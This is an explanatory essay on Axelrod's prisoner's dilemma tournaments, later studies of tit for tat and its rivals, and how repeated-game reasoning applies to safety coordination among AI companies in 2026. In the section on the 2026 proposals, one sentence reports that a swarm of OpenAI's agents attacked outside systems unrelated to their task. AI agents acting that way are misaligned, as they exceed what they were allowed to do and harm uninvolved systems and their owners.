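# Axelrod's iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments and coordination between AI companies

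## What did Axelrod's tournaments test, and why did tit for tat win?

Around 1979, Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, organised two tournaments in which computer programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each pair of programs played the same game of cooperation and betrayal repeatedly, and the program with the highest total score won the tournament. Tit for tat, the simplest program in the field, won both times. It cooperates on the first move, then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod reported the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and the second in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and made both central to his book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

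The book is about whether self-interested parties can cooperate when no authority enforces it. Axelrod concluded that they can if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, thought they could not and therefore needed a strong government. Axelrod cared most about applying the idea to rival states, and a more recent application is to rival AI companies.

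### One round, and many

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in about 1950. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom can confess against the other in the hope of a lighter sentence. In the general form, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will choose. Axelrod's tournaments used these payoffs:

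| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| You defect | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Since defecting earns more either way for both players, two sensible players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs produce the dilemma as long as T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0) and R is more than the average of T and S. The second condition ensures that players score more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other, which here would average 2.5 points per round.

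Axelrod also ruled out most of the ways people get around such situations in practice. The players cannot make binding promises, walk away, eliminate each other or change the payoffs, and each knows nothing about the other except how the two have played so far. "Cooperation" is a neutral term here, and it includes two firms keeping their prices high at their customers' expense.

Players can have a reason to cooperate if they may meet again, because defecting now can lose them points later. Axelrod describes this as the future casting a shadow back on the present. He uses w for the weight of the next move's payoff relative to the current one's. This weight is lower when the players are less likely to meet again or care less about later payoffs. If w is 0.9, for example, 3 points on every move are worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 points, in total.

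Once w is high enough, no rule is best against every opponent. The best response to a player who always defects is to always defect. But against grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever, it is best never to defect. How well a rule does therefore depends on who else is playing, and Axelrod could not work that out from theory alone. A tournament could at least supply a field of opponents chosen by knowledgeable people.

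### The first tournament

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each game lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the round robin five times to make the average scores more stable. In a game, two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

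Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted, averaged 504 points per game. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500, and RANDOM came last with 276. The top eight programs, and no others, were "nice", Axelrod's word for a rule that is never the first to defect, except possibly in the last couple of moves. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

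Programs designed to get away with occasional defections mostly lowered their own scores. JOSS, by the mathematician Johann Joss, played tit for tat but defected a tenth of the time after the other player had cooperated. In one game against tit for tat, it first did this on move 6. Tit for tat retaliated, JOSS retaliated in turn, and the two kept alternating defections. After JOSS made a second unprovoked defection on move 25, both programs defected on every move. JOSS won 241 to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each program 600 points.

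Tit for tat lost that game, and it can never do better than tie. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it can't exploit a partner more often than the partner exploits it. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) counted no wins for tit for tat in the first tournament's score table and eleven for the runner-up. (Amnon Rapoport, who co-wrote that paper, had also helped write the program that came sixth. He is a different person from Anatol.) Tit for tat came first because Axelrod ranked programs by total points, and it had many draws with good scores.

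Niceness explains why eight programs finished on top but not how they ranked, since nice programs all score about 600 with one another. Axelrod traced their order mainly to two lower-placed programs he called kingmakers, one by James Graaskamp and the other named DOWNING. DOWNING kept a running estimate of how the other player responded to its moves and chose whatever would score the most in the long run according to that estimate. Its initial estimate treated the other player as unresponsive, so it defected on the first two moves, and most games went badly from there.

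| Nice program, in order of finish | Score with Graaskamp | Score with DOWNING | Average over all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 597 | 597 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 433 | 158 | 486 |
| Grofman | 376 | 309 | 482 |
| Shubik | 348 | 271 | 481 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 319 | 200 | 478 |
| Friedman | 307 | 207 | 473 |
| Davis | 307 | 194 | 472 |

Only tit for tat reached near-complete cooperation with both, while cooperation broke down for the other nice programs. Against the remaining thirteen opponents, tit for tat had the lowest total of the eight nice programs, so its victory depended on those two matchups.

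Axelrod found three other rules that would have outscored tit for tat in this tournament. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and would have averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample entry, but nobody submitted it. Another was a version of DOWNING with a more optimistic opening assumption, which would have averaged 542. Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive for their own good and too slow to forgive.

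### The second tournament

Axelrod then sent out the full analysis and asked for new entries. He received sixty-two from six countries, many from readers of small-computer magazines. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. They all knew that tit for tat had won and roughly why. Anyone could have submitted it again, but only Anatol Rapoport did. In the surviving code, the rule amounts to two assignments, which set the first move to "cooperate" and each later move to the opponent's previous one.

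The payoffs stayed the same, but Axelrod changed the length of the games because a player who knows which move is last has a reason to defect on it. Under the new rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, which makes the median game 200 moves long. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that Axelrod drew five lengths beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves), instead of ending games at random during play, and used the same five for every pair.

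Tit for tat won again, narrowly, with 434.7 points per game to 433.9 for a program by Danny Champion. Unbroken cooperation would have earned 453. Nice programs again did better, making up all but one of the top fifteen and only one of the bottom fifteen. Tit for tat also finished first overall when Knight and colleagues reran the surviving programs.

In the second tournament, a program could lose many points by being forgiving. Some entrants had read the first report as advice to be nice and forgiving, and others had seen a chance to exploit those who followed it. A program called TESTER defected on the first move. If the other player ever retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat for the rest of the game; if not, it went on to defect on every other move. Tit for two tats never punishes a single defection, so TESTER could exploit it for the whole game. TRANQUILIZER waited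 a dozen or two moves before trying the same thing. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament, but it finished twenty-fourth in the second.

TRANQUILIZER and TESTER gained little from trying to exploit other programs. They came twenty-seventh and forty-sixth because too many of the others retaliated. Tit for tat answered each defection on the next move, so continuing to defect would have lowered their scores, and it cooperated again as soon as they did.

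Axelrod tried to find out in two ways whether a different set of entrants would have produced a different winner. The first began with the finding that a program's scores against just five of the others accounted for 96 percent of the variance in overall results. Axelrod treated each of the five as representing a type of opponent and constructed six hypothetical tournaments. Five of these each made one type five times as heavy, and one did the same with the part of the scores that the five programs left unexplained. Tit for tat won five of the six tournaments and came second in the other, behind a program that had ranked forty-ninth in the real one.

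The second was an ecological simulation, in which Axelrod gave every program an equal share of a population. Each program's share in the next generation was proportional to its current share multiplied by its average score against the current mix of programs. Programs that scored well became more common, so every program met them more often. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the field had almost vanished.

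HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak programs. Then the weak programs died out, and by the thousandth generation HARRINGTON had too. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

These two tests are good tests of whether tit for tat won because of a lucky mix of opponents, but they use only the same sixty-three programs, so they are weaker tests of whether it would do well against very different ones. Axelrod also concedes that tit for tat may have benefited from its fame, because entrants expected to meet it and wrote programs that would cooperate with it.

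### Axelrod's explanation and advice

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first. It is retaliatory, which makes exploiting it unprofitable. It is forgiving, since it answers each defection with only one of its own. And it is clear, so other players can work out its strategy and adjust.

The evidence for the four properties is uneven. Niceness has the clearest support, from the rankings in both tournaments. Retaliation has to be balanced against forgiveness, and the results for tit for two tats show that the right balance depends on the other programs in the tournament. Clarity is more of an interpretation, because the scores don't measure it directly. Short programs, which are not necessarily clear ones, did no better on average than long ones in either tournament. Axelrod's best argument for clarity is that several elaborate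 programs behaved so erratically that opponents could not distinguish them from RANDOM and stopped cooperating with them.

Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from this for anyone in a long-running prisoner's dilemma: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. People seem to find the first one hard. Axelrod often had students play the game in class, telling them to collect points as if each were worth a dollar and to ignore how the other player was doing. They compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one of them defected to get ahead, the other defected to catch up, and both ended up with fewer points than they could have had. A player who wants to beat the other player, rather than do well, is no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma but a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and tit for tat doesn't help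 in that kind of game.

### How much the future has to matter

The advice also assumes that w is large, and Axelrod worked out how large. Suppose everyone plays tit for tat. When could a newcomer gain by doing something else? Tit for tat remembers only one move, so whatever is worth doing to it once is worth repeating, and only two alternatives to steady cooperation need checking: defecting always, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Against tit for tat, the three courses are worth:

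- always cooperating: R/(1 − w)
- always defecting: T + wP/(1 − w), the temptation once and the punishment ever after
- alternating, starting with a defection: (T + wS)/(1 − w²)

Against tit for tat, cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and at least as good as alternating between defection and cooperation when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for tat is stable if w meets both conditions, meaning that no single newcomer can do better with another rule.

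With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first fraction is 2/4 and the second is 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3, set by the alternating player. That player gains 2 points by defecting (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 points by making peace on the next move (0 instead of 3). The later loss counts as 3w, which exceeds 2 only when w is above 2/3. When w is between 1/2 and 2/3, permanent defection does worse than steady cooperation, but alternating between defection and cooperation still does better.

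| Course of play against tit for tat | w = 0.9 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 4.3 |
| Alternate | 26.3 | 5.5 |
| Always defect | 14 | 5.4 |

(Axelrod gives 6.2 for alternation at w = 0.3, which looks like a slip; the formula yields 5.5.)

Each game in the second tournament had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move, so w was about 0.997, far above the threshold of 2/3. At that w, a player facing tit for tat can expect about 867 points by always cooperating and about 293 by always defecting. The tournament therefore tested how to play when future moves matter enormously. It could not show what programs would do with w close to 2/3, where cooperation is fragile.

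A high w makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A population that always defects is also stable against any lone newcomer, whatever the value of w, because a single cooperator has nobody to cooperate with. Axelrod's solution is for cooperators to arrive in a small group. At w = 0.9, two constant defectors earn 10 points each when they play each other, a tit for tat player earns 9 against a defector, and two tit for tat players earn 30 each. If a share p of a tit for tat player's interactions are with other tit for tat players, it does better than the defectors when 30p + 9(1 − p) exceeds 10, which requires p above 1/21, or about 5 percent.

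Reciprocity breaks down when w falls. Axelrod cites the observation that when a manufacturer begins to fail, even its best customers find excuses not to pay. They no longer expect to need its goodwill. Parties who want to keep w high can meet more often or split a large bargain into many small steps, as negotiators do with staged disarmament, so that cheating on any one step gains little compared with what is still to come. Fast detection also helps, because a defection that stays hidden for a long time delays the reply.

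### The trenches

Axelrod's main historical case is the "live and let live" system of the First World War. Between major battles on the Western Front, soldiers on both sides often avoided hurting each other, against their orders. Axelrod relied on the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who examined diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the fifty-seven British divisions and estimated that such truces occurred in about a third of the divisions' tours in the trenches.

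It was Axelrod, not Ashworth, who described this as a prisoner's dilemma. He treated the battalions facing each other across no man's land, each of about a thousand men, as the players. He reasoned that each side preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing, but at any given moment did better by shooting, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Methodology as ideology*, rejects that last step. He argues that soldiers who held their fire immediately reduced their own risk, so they faced no dilemma and their restraint can be explained without a theory of repeated games. In a post on Good Authority, a political science site, Gelman credits Joanne Gowa with making the same point in a 1986 review of the book. This seems the more natural reading for the individual rifleman, because firing put him in immediate danger while the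 benefit of a weaker enemy was distant. But it accounts less well for how carefully each side matched the other's restraint and the injuries it inflicted. The truces are better evidence that enemies can reciprocate than that these enemies were in a prisoner's dilemma.

The truces usually began by accident. Both sides ate at about the same hour, and the guns fell quiet while ration parties were out. Bad weather also stopped the fighting, which sometimes did not fully resume. Commanders could suppress open fraternisation with courts martial, as they did after Christmas 1914, but a silence that nobody had negotiated was harder to punish. The truces lasted because the same units stayed opposite each other for long periods. Battalions changed places with their reserves about every eight days, but the men leaving explained the local understandings to their replacements.

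Each side also showed that it could retaliate. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. When one side broke the truce, the other often fired back two or three shots for every one, more than tit for tat calls for.

Headquarters wanted constant pressure on the enemy but could not tell from a distance who was shooting to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land. Raids put an end to this deception because units could not fake them. Between ten and two hundred men attacked the enemy's trench under orders to kill or capture whoever was in it, and either prisoners or their own casualties proved that they had gone. After a raid, the side that had been attacked did not know whether more would follow, and the raiders knew only that revenge would come at some point. Since headquarters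 ordered the replies as well, the battalions could no longer let a quarrel die down. The British High Command began the raids largely to show its French allies that it was doing its share, and had not been aiming at the truces.

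## How far do the tournament results hold under other conditions?

Axelrod ran both tournaments with the same set of payoffs and the entries he received, and no program made a move by mistake. Later researchers changed each of those conditions and tried other ways of picking a winner.

### Rerunning the second tournament

Chance played some part in the 1980 result, because several programs made random choices and each pair met only five times. To measure this, Knight and colleagues ran the surviving code of all sixty-three programs 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won 31 percent, so Axelrod could easily have had a different winner. Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, dropped to twelfth after the researchers corrected a fault in its code. Nobody knows whether that fault affected the 1980 scores.

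Borufsen's program is a more elaborate version of tit for tat. It usually copies the other player's last move, but it has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks whether the other player looks random or mostly defects, and if so it starts defecting. Tit for tat and Borufsen's program together won about 95 percent of the runs.

The opponents made it easier for tit for tat to do well. Entrants had expected to meet it, and the field as a whole cooperated on 75 percent of moves. Knight and colleagues tested what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries by adding every possible set of one, two, three or four rules from 209 others in a modern software library. Tit for tat won between 61 and 85 percent of the resulting tournaments, almost 79 million in all, depending on how many rules were added.

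Tit for tat did much worse when all 209 additional rules were added at once, making a field of 272. Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in sixteenth place, and tit for tat finished below it. Most of the leaders were rules that a computer had tuned by trial and error over many games. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper et al., 2017) introduced many of these trained rules. In that paper's own field of 176 rules, tit for tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions. The trained rules had been trained against opponents from the same library, which accounts for some of their lead. But a hand-written variant of tit for tat that breaks out of alternating retaliation came third among the 272.

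Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat, and they endorse a revised version of Axelrod's advice. It comes from Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, who ran 45,600 tournaments between random selections from 195 rules and found none that did well in every type of tournament. Their advice is:

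- Be a little envious.
- Be nice if there are no mistakes or the games are long.
- Reciprocate both cooperation and defection, but retaliate readily in short games and be generous when moves can go wrong.
- It's fine to be clever.
- Cooperate about as much as the rest of the field does.

This advice keeps two of Axelrod's four points, with conditions, and reverses the other two. "A little envious" describes rules that cooperate with strong opponents and exploit weak ones. Exploiting weak opponents helps a rule only while some remain (HARRINGTON died out once they were gone), and a round robin keeps all of them in until the end. The advice to be envious is therefore sounder for a single tournament than for a long-running relationship with one rival.

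### Other formats, scores and payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues reused the scores from Axelrod's first tournament to test a different format. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won 11 percent of these tournaments, compared with 30 percent for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 25 percent for Stein and Rapoport's. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 percent of cases, but won only about a quarter of its finals.

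In the score table, the programs by Tideman and Chieruzzi and by Stein and Rapoport each beat tit for tat 600 to 595 by defecting at the very end of the game. Nice programs otherwise all score 600 with one another, so those 5 points could decide a final. Axelrod had already dealt with this in the second tournament by hiding the length of the games. The regrouping also barely weakened his broader conclusion, since the eight nice programs won 99.7 percent of the regrouped tournaments.

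Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for tat, which never wins a match, came last, and the program with the most wins had come eleventh on points. Counting wins is a poor test of how to handle a prisoner's dilemma, because a program that always defects can never lose a match, however few points it collects. *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) found that extortionate rules, which try to secure a larger share of the points than the other player, win many matches but rank poorly on total score. A few other rules did well on both measures.

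The argument about payoffs has less support, because Rapoport and colleagues ran no tournament with different values. They conjectured that tit for tat might lose if T, R, P and S were 200, 1, −1 and −200, since a single betrayal could wipe out the gains from a long run of cooperation. In support, they cite simulations by Kretz, in which different payoffs produced different winners, and experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, whose human players cooperated between 27 and 77 percent of the time depending on the payoffs. Payoffs this extreme would make cooperation more fragile, because they raise the value of w at which tit for tat becomes stable from 2/3 to 199/201, or about 0.99. The second tournament's w of 0.997 would be just high enough.

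### When moves go wrong

Tit for tat has more trouble with noise, a small chance that a player carries out or perceives a move wrongly. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1 percent chance of being reversed, tit for tat fell behind several of the other original entries. Borufsen's program, which came tenth, also beat it. Cooperation across the field fell from 75 to 65 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have planned for mistakes if Axelrod had announced them. Some had prepared anyway, and in the field of 272 rules, the best original entry came fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent.

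Two tit for tat players show the problem most clearly. Suppose one of them defects by accident in round 2:

| Round | First player | Second player | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |

Each player is now copying the other's last move, so the alternation continues until one of them slips again, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If the next slip turns a defection into cooperation, both players go back to cooperating, but if it turns cooperation into a defection, both defect every round and score 1 until another slip.

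In the long run, two tit for tat players who sometimes make mistakes spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, half alternating, with one cooperating while the other defects, and a quarter both defecting. Each averages 2.25 points a round. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players choosing at random would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer delays the decline but doesn't improve the long-run average. With a 1 percent chance of error on each move, the two players can expect about 2.46 points a round each over a 200-move game.

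One remedy is generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection. The version suited to Axelrod's payoffs forgives a third of defections at random, so an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives. If the rule forgave more often, other players could gain by defecting occasionally. Defecting once against it gains 2 points, and returning to cooperation on the next move loses 3 if the rule retaliates. It retaliates two times in three, so the expected loss is also 2. When Knight and colleagues added the rules from a 2012 tournament to Axelrod's second field, this version finished third and tit for tat fourth, even without noise.

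Another remedy is win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, it scores 5 and defects again, while the other scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported the rule's unexpected success in evolutionary simulations. But the rule cooperates every other round with a player who always defects. The defector alternates between scoring 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation would bring.

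*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) presents a rule that corrects mistakes without randomness and still resists repeated exploitation. Its main results assume that players sometimes make the wrong move but always see correctly what happened. Misperceptions are harder to repair, because one player may be retaliating for a defection the other doesn't know about.

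### What the theory allows

A tournament can only compare the rules that people enter. Game theorists have looked at all possible rules, and their results give little reason to expect a single best one.

A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by switching to another rule while the other player keeps theirs. By the folk theorem, when w is high enough, such equilibria can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players at least as much as mutual defection (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). For example, two grim trigger players are in equilibrium and average 3 points each, and two constant defectors are also in equilibrium but average 1 point each.

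Very unequal arrangements can also be equilibria. Suppose one player defects every other round, the other always cooperates, and each will defect forever if the other departs from this pattern. The first player averages 4 points a round and the second 1.5. At w = 0.9 the second player does best to keep cooperating, because the alternative is permanent mutual defection at 1 point a round. A high w therefore also leaves open how the players will divide the gains from cooperation.

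Evolutionary stability is a stricter test. A strategy passes if a population using it would outscore any rare newcomer. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, passes this test. They thought this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about how reciprocity evolves.

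In a population of tit for tat players, someone who always cooperates behaves exactly like everybody else and gets the same score, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. Constant defectors can then exploit them and spread, although they could not have invaded a pure tit for tat population.

Tit for two tats can enter the population in the same way, and it may then do better than tit for tat. Suppose a few players arrive who defect on the first move and then play tit for tat. Tit for tat alternates defections with them and averages 2.5 points per move. Tit for two tats ignores the opening defection and scores 3 on every later move.

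García and van Veelen extend the argument to every equilibrium of the repeated game. Some sequence of new strategies can always undermine an equilibrium, however sophisticated the strategies are, so populations should move back and forth between cooperation and defection. Axelrod's 1987 evolutionary simulations already showed such cycles.

Boyd later showed, in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Errors expose differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden. For example, a win-stay lose-shift player who defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator scores 5, keeps defecting and comes out ahead, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread unnoticed.

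How new rules arise and spread also matters. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes evolutionary dynamics that can lead to almost full cooperation in settings where defection would normally take over. The instability results show that cooperation can always break down, but not how often it will.

### People and language models

The chance of future rounds also affects how people play. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against a robot that they knew was using grim trigger. The players cooperated more in the first round when the game was more likely to continue, though they cooperated more overall than theory predicted.

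Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in evolutionary tournaments against ten classic rules and told them the chance that each round would be the last. When that chance was 10, 25 and 75 percent, w, the chance of another round, was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so only the last was below the 2/3 that tit for tat needs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85, 77 and 2 percent of its moves in the three conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88, 87 and 96 percent, and in the 75 percent tournament both it and tit for tat died out by the third of five phases. The results show that a model may respond strongly to a game likely to end soon, or hardly at all. These were small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and each tournament ran only once, so the results are weak evidence about how current models would play.

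This work supports Axelrod's claim that conditional cooperation can last between self-interested players who expect enough further rounds. That claim rests on the theory as well as the tournaments, and it doesn't depend on which nice rule wins. The claim that tit for tat is the best rule is much less robust. It holds up well when opponents resemble Axelrod's entrants, rules are ranked by total points, and nobody makes mistakes. When mistakes are common, a player who wants cooperation to last should usually forgive more than tit for tat does, while still retaliating often enough to make defection unprofitable.

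## How is repeated-game reasoning applied to AI companies?

Frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable AI models, face a choice much like the one in Axelrod's tournaments. Testing a model and building safeguards takes time, so a company that skimps on this work can get ahead of its rivals. If they all skimp, each keeps about the same position but sells a more dangerous product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

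| In the tournaments | Among AI companies |
|---|---|
| Two programs | Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI |
| Cooperating | Testing thoroughly, keeping safeguards, delaying a risky release, or pacing (slowing capability gains by agreement so that safety work keeps up) |
| Defecting | Doing less of this in order to move faster |
| Each player sees every move | Companies see each other's products and published reports, but little of the work behind them |
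| The punishment is to defect in return | A company can cut its own safeguards, or staff, customers and governments can penalise the defector |

The payoffs are the least certain part of the comparison. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but it doesn't always, because latecomers can build on the leader's research. If being first brings little advantage, there may be no prisoner's dilemma.

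They then ask when a company should cooperate if it thinks its rival will do so with probability p. In Axelrod's notation, it should cooperate when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. Five things therefore favour cooperation: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome if everyone defects.

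In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by defecting, however much it trusts its rival. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose a company must choose between tit for tat and always defecting, and its rival will do one or the other. With Axelrod's payoffs and w (the weight of each round relative to the one before) at 0.9, tit for tat is better if the chance that the rival also plays it is above 6 percent. At w = 0.7, the chance has to be above 27 percent. These figures are not estimates for real companies, but they show that cooperation takes more trust when the future matters less.

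### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task.

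Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside "embedded evaluators" the kind of ongoing access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

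On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

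On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Four of Axelrod's suggestions for promoting cooperation fit these proposals: making the future matter more, changing the payoffs, teaching reciprocity, and helping players recognise what others have done.

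### Making the future matter more

AI development may be a race with no finish line, in which companies try to stay ahead rather than reach a particular goal first. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in such a race would still have a reason to hurry. But they would also face each other repeatedly, with each generation of models as another round, unless one company got so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered.

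The regular meetings promised in the accord help a little, since a company that breaks its word will soon have to meet the others again. OpenAI's series of limits could help more, because it splits one large decision into small steps, as in staged disarmament. This works only if companies discover cheating before the next step. Askell and colleagues recommend a similar approach to openness, in which companies reveal more in steps as others do the same.

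### Changing the payoffs

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they rarely cut safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They expect weaker pressure on AI companies, since customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

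An industry can set its own rules, but it may need an outside authority to enforce them. Askell and colleagues compare two American examples, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, and one likely reason is that a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties. The White House accord created no new legal requirements, which makes it more like Responsible Care. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can take over its own development.

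Companies also have a lot to gain by hurrying. According to Basu, a prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that leaked in September described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Reputation, however, can give a company a reason to be careful even if its rivals do nothing in return, because staff, customers and governments can reward it. Amodei calls the result a "race to the top" and gives recruiting as his main example. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

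This mechanism differs from tit for tat. The other companies copy the practice because they want to hire people, whether or not Anthropic planned to retaliate. If the rewards were large enough, each company would do better by being careful, whatever its rivals did. R would then exceed T and S would exceed P, so the companies would no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he has an obvious stake in the strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of the practice's importance. He also argues that Anthropic encourages others to race on capabilities as well as safety, because it sets its example by competing at the frontier. Amodei accepts part of this second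 point, saying that leading makes the example more powerful but also speeds up the field.

Recruits can also reward only what they can see, so the mechanism should work better for a published policy than for something like how closely a company monitors its agents at night. Public opinion has a similar weakness, because it changes a company's payoffs only if people act on it as customers or voters. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good.

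### Reciprocity between rivals

Direct reciprocity requires companies to respond to one another's actions, and some have written such responses into their safety policies. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep stronger safeguards than the other developer.

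Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It dropped a commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and said it would delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

Both policies protect a company from the sucker's payoff, which is the result of being the only one to hold back. Neither is tit for tat, because OpenAI's rule is to respond to a defection with a smaller one, and Anthropic's delay depends on how advanced its rivals are rather than how carefully they behave. A careful company close behind Anthropic gets no clear reward under this rule.

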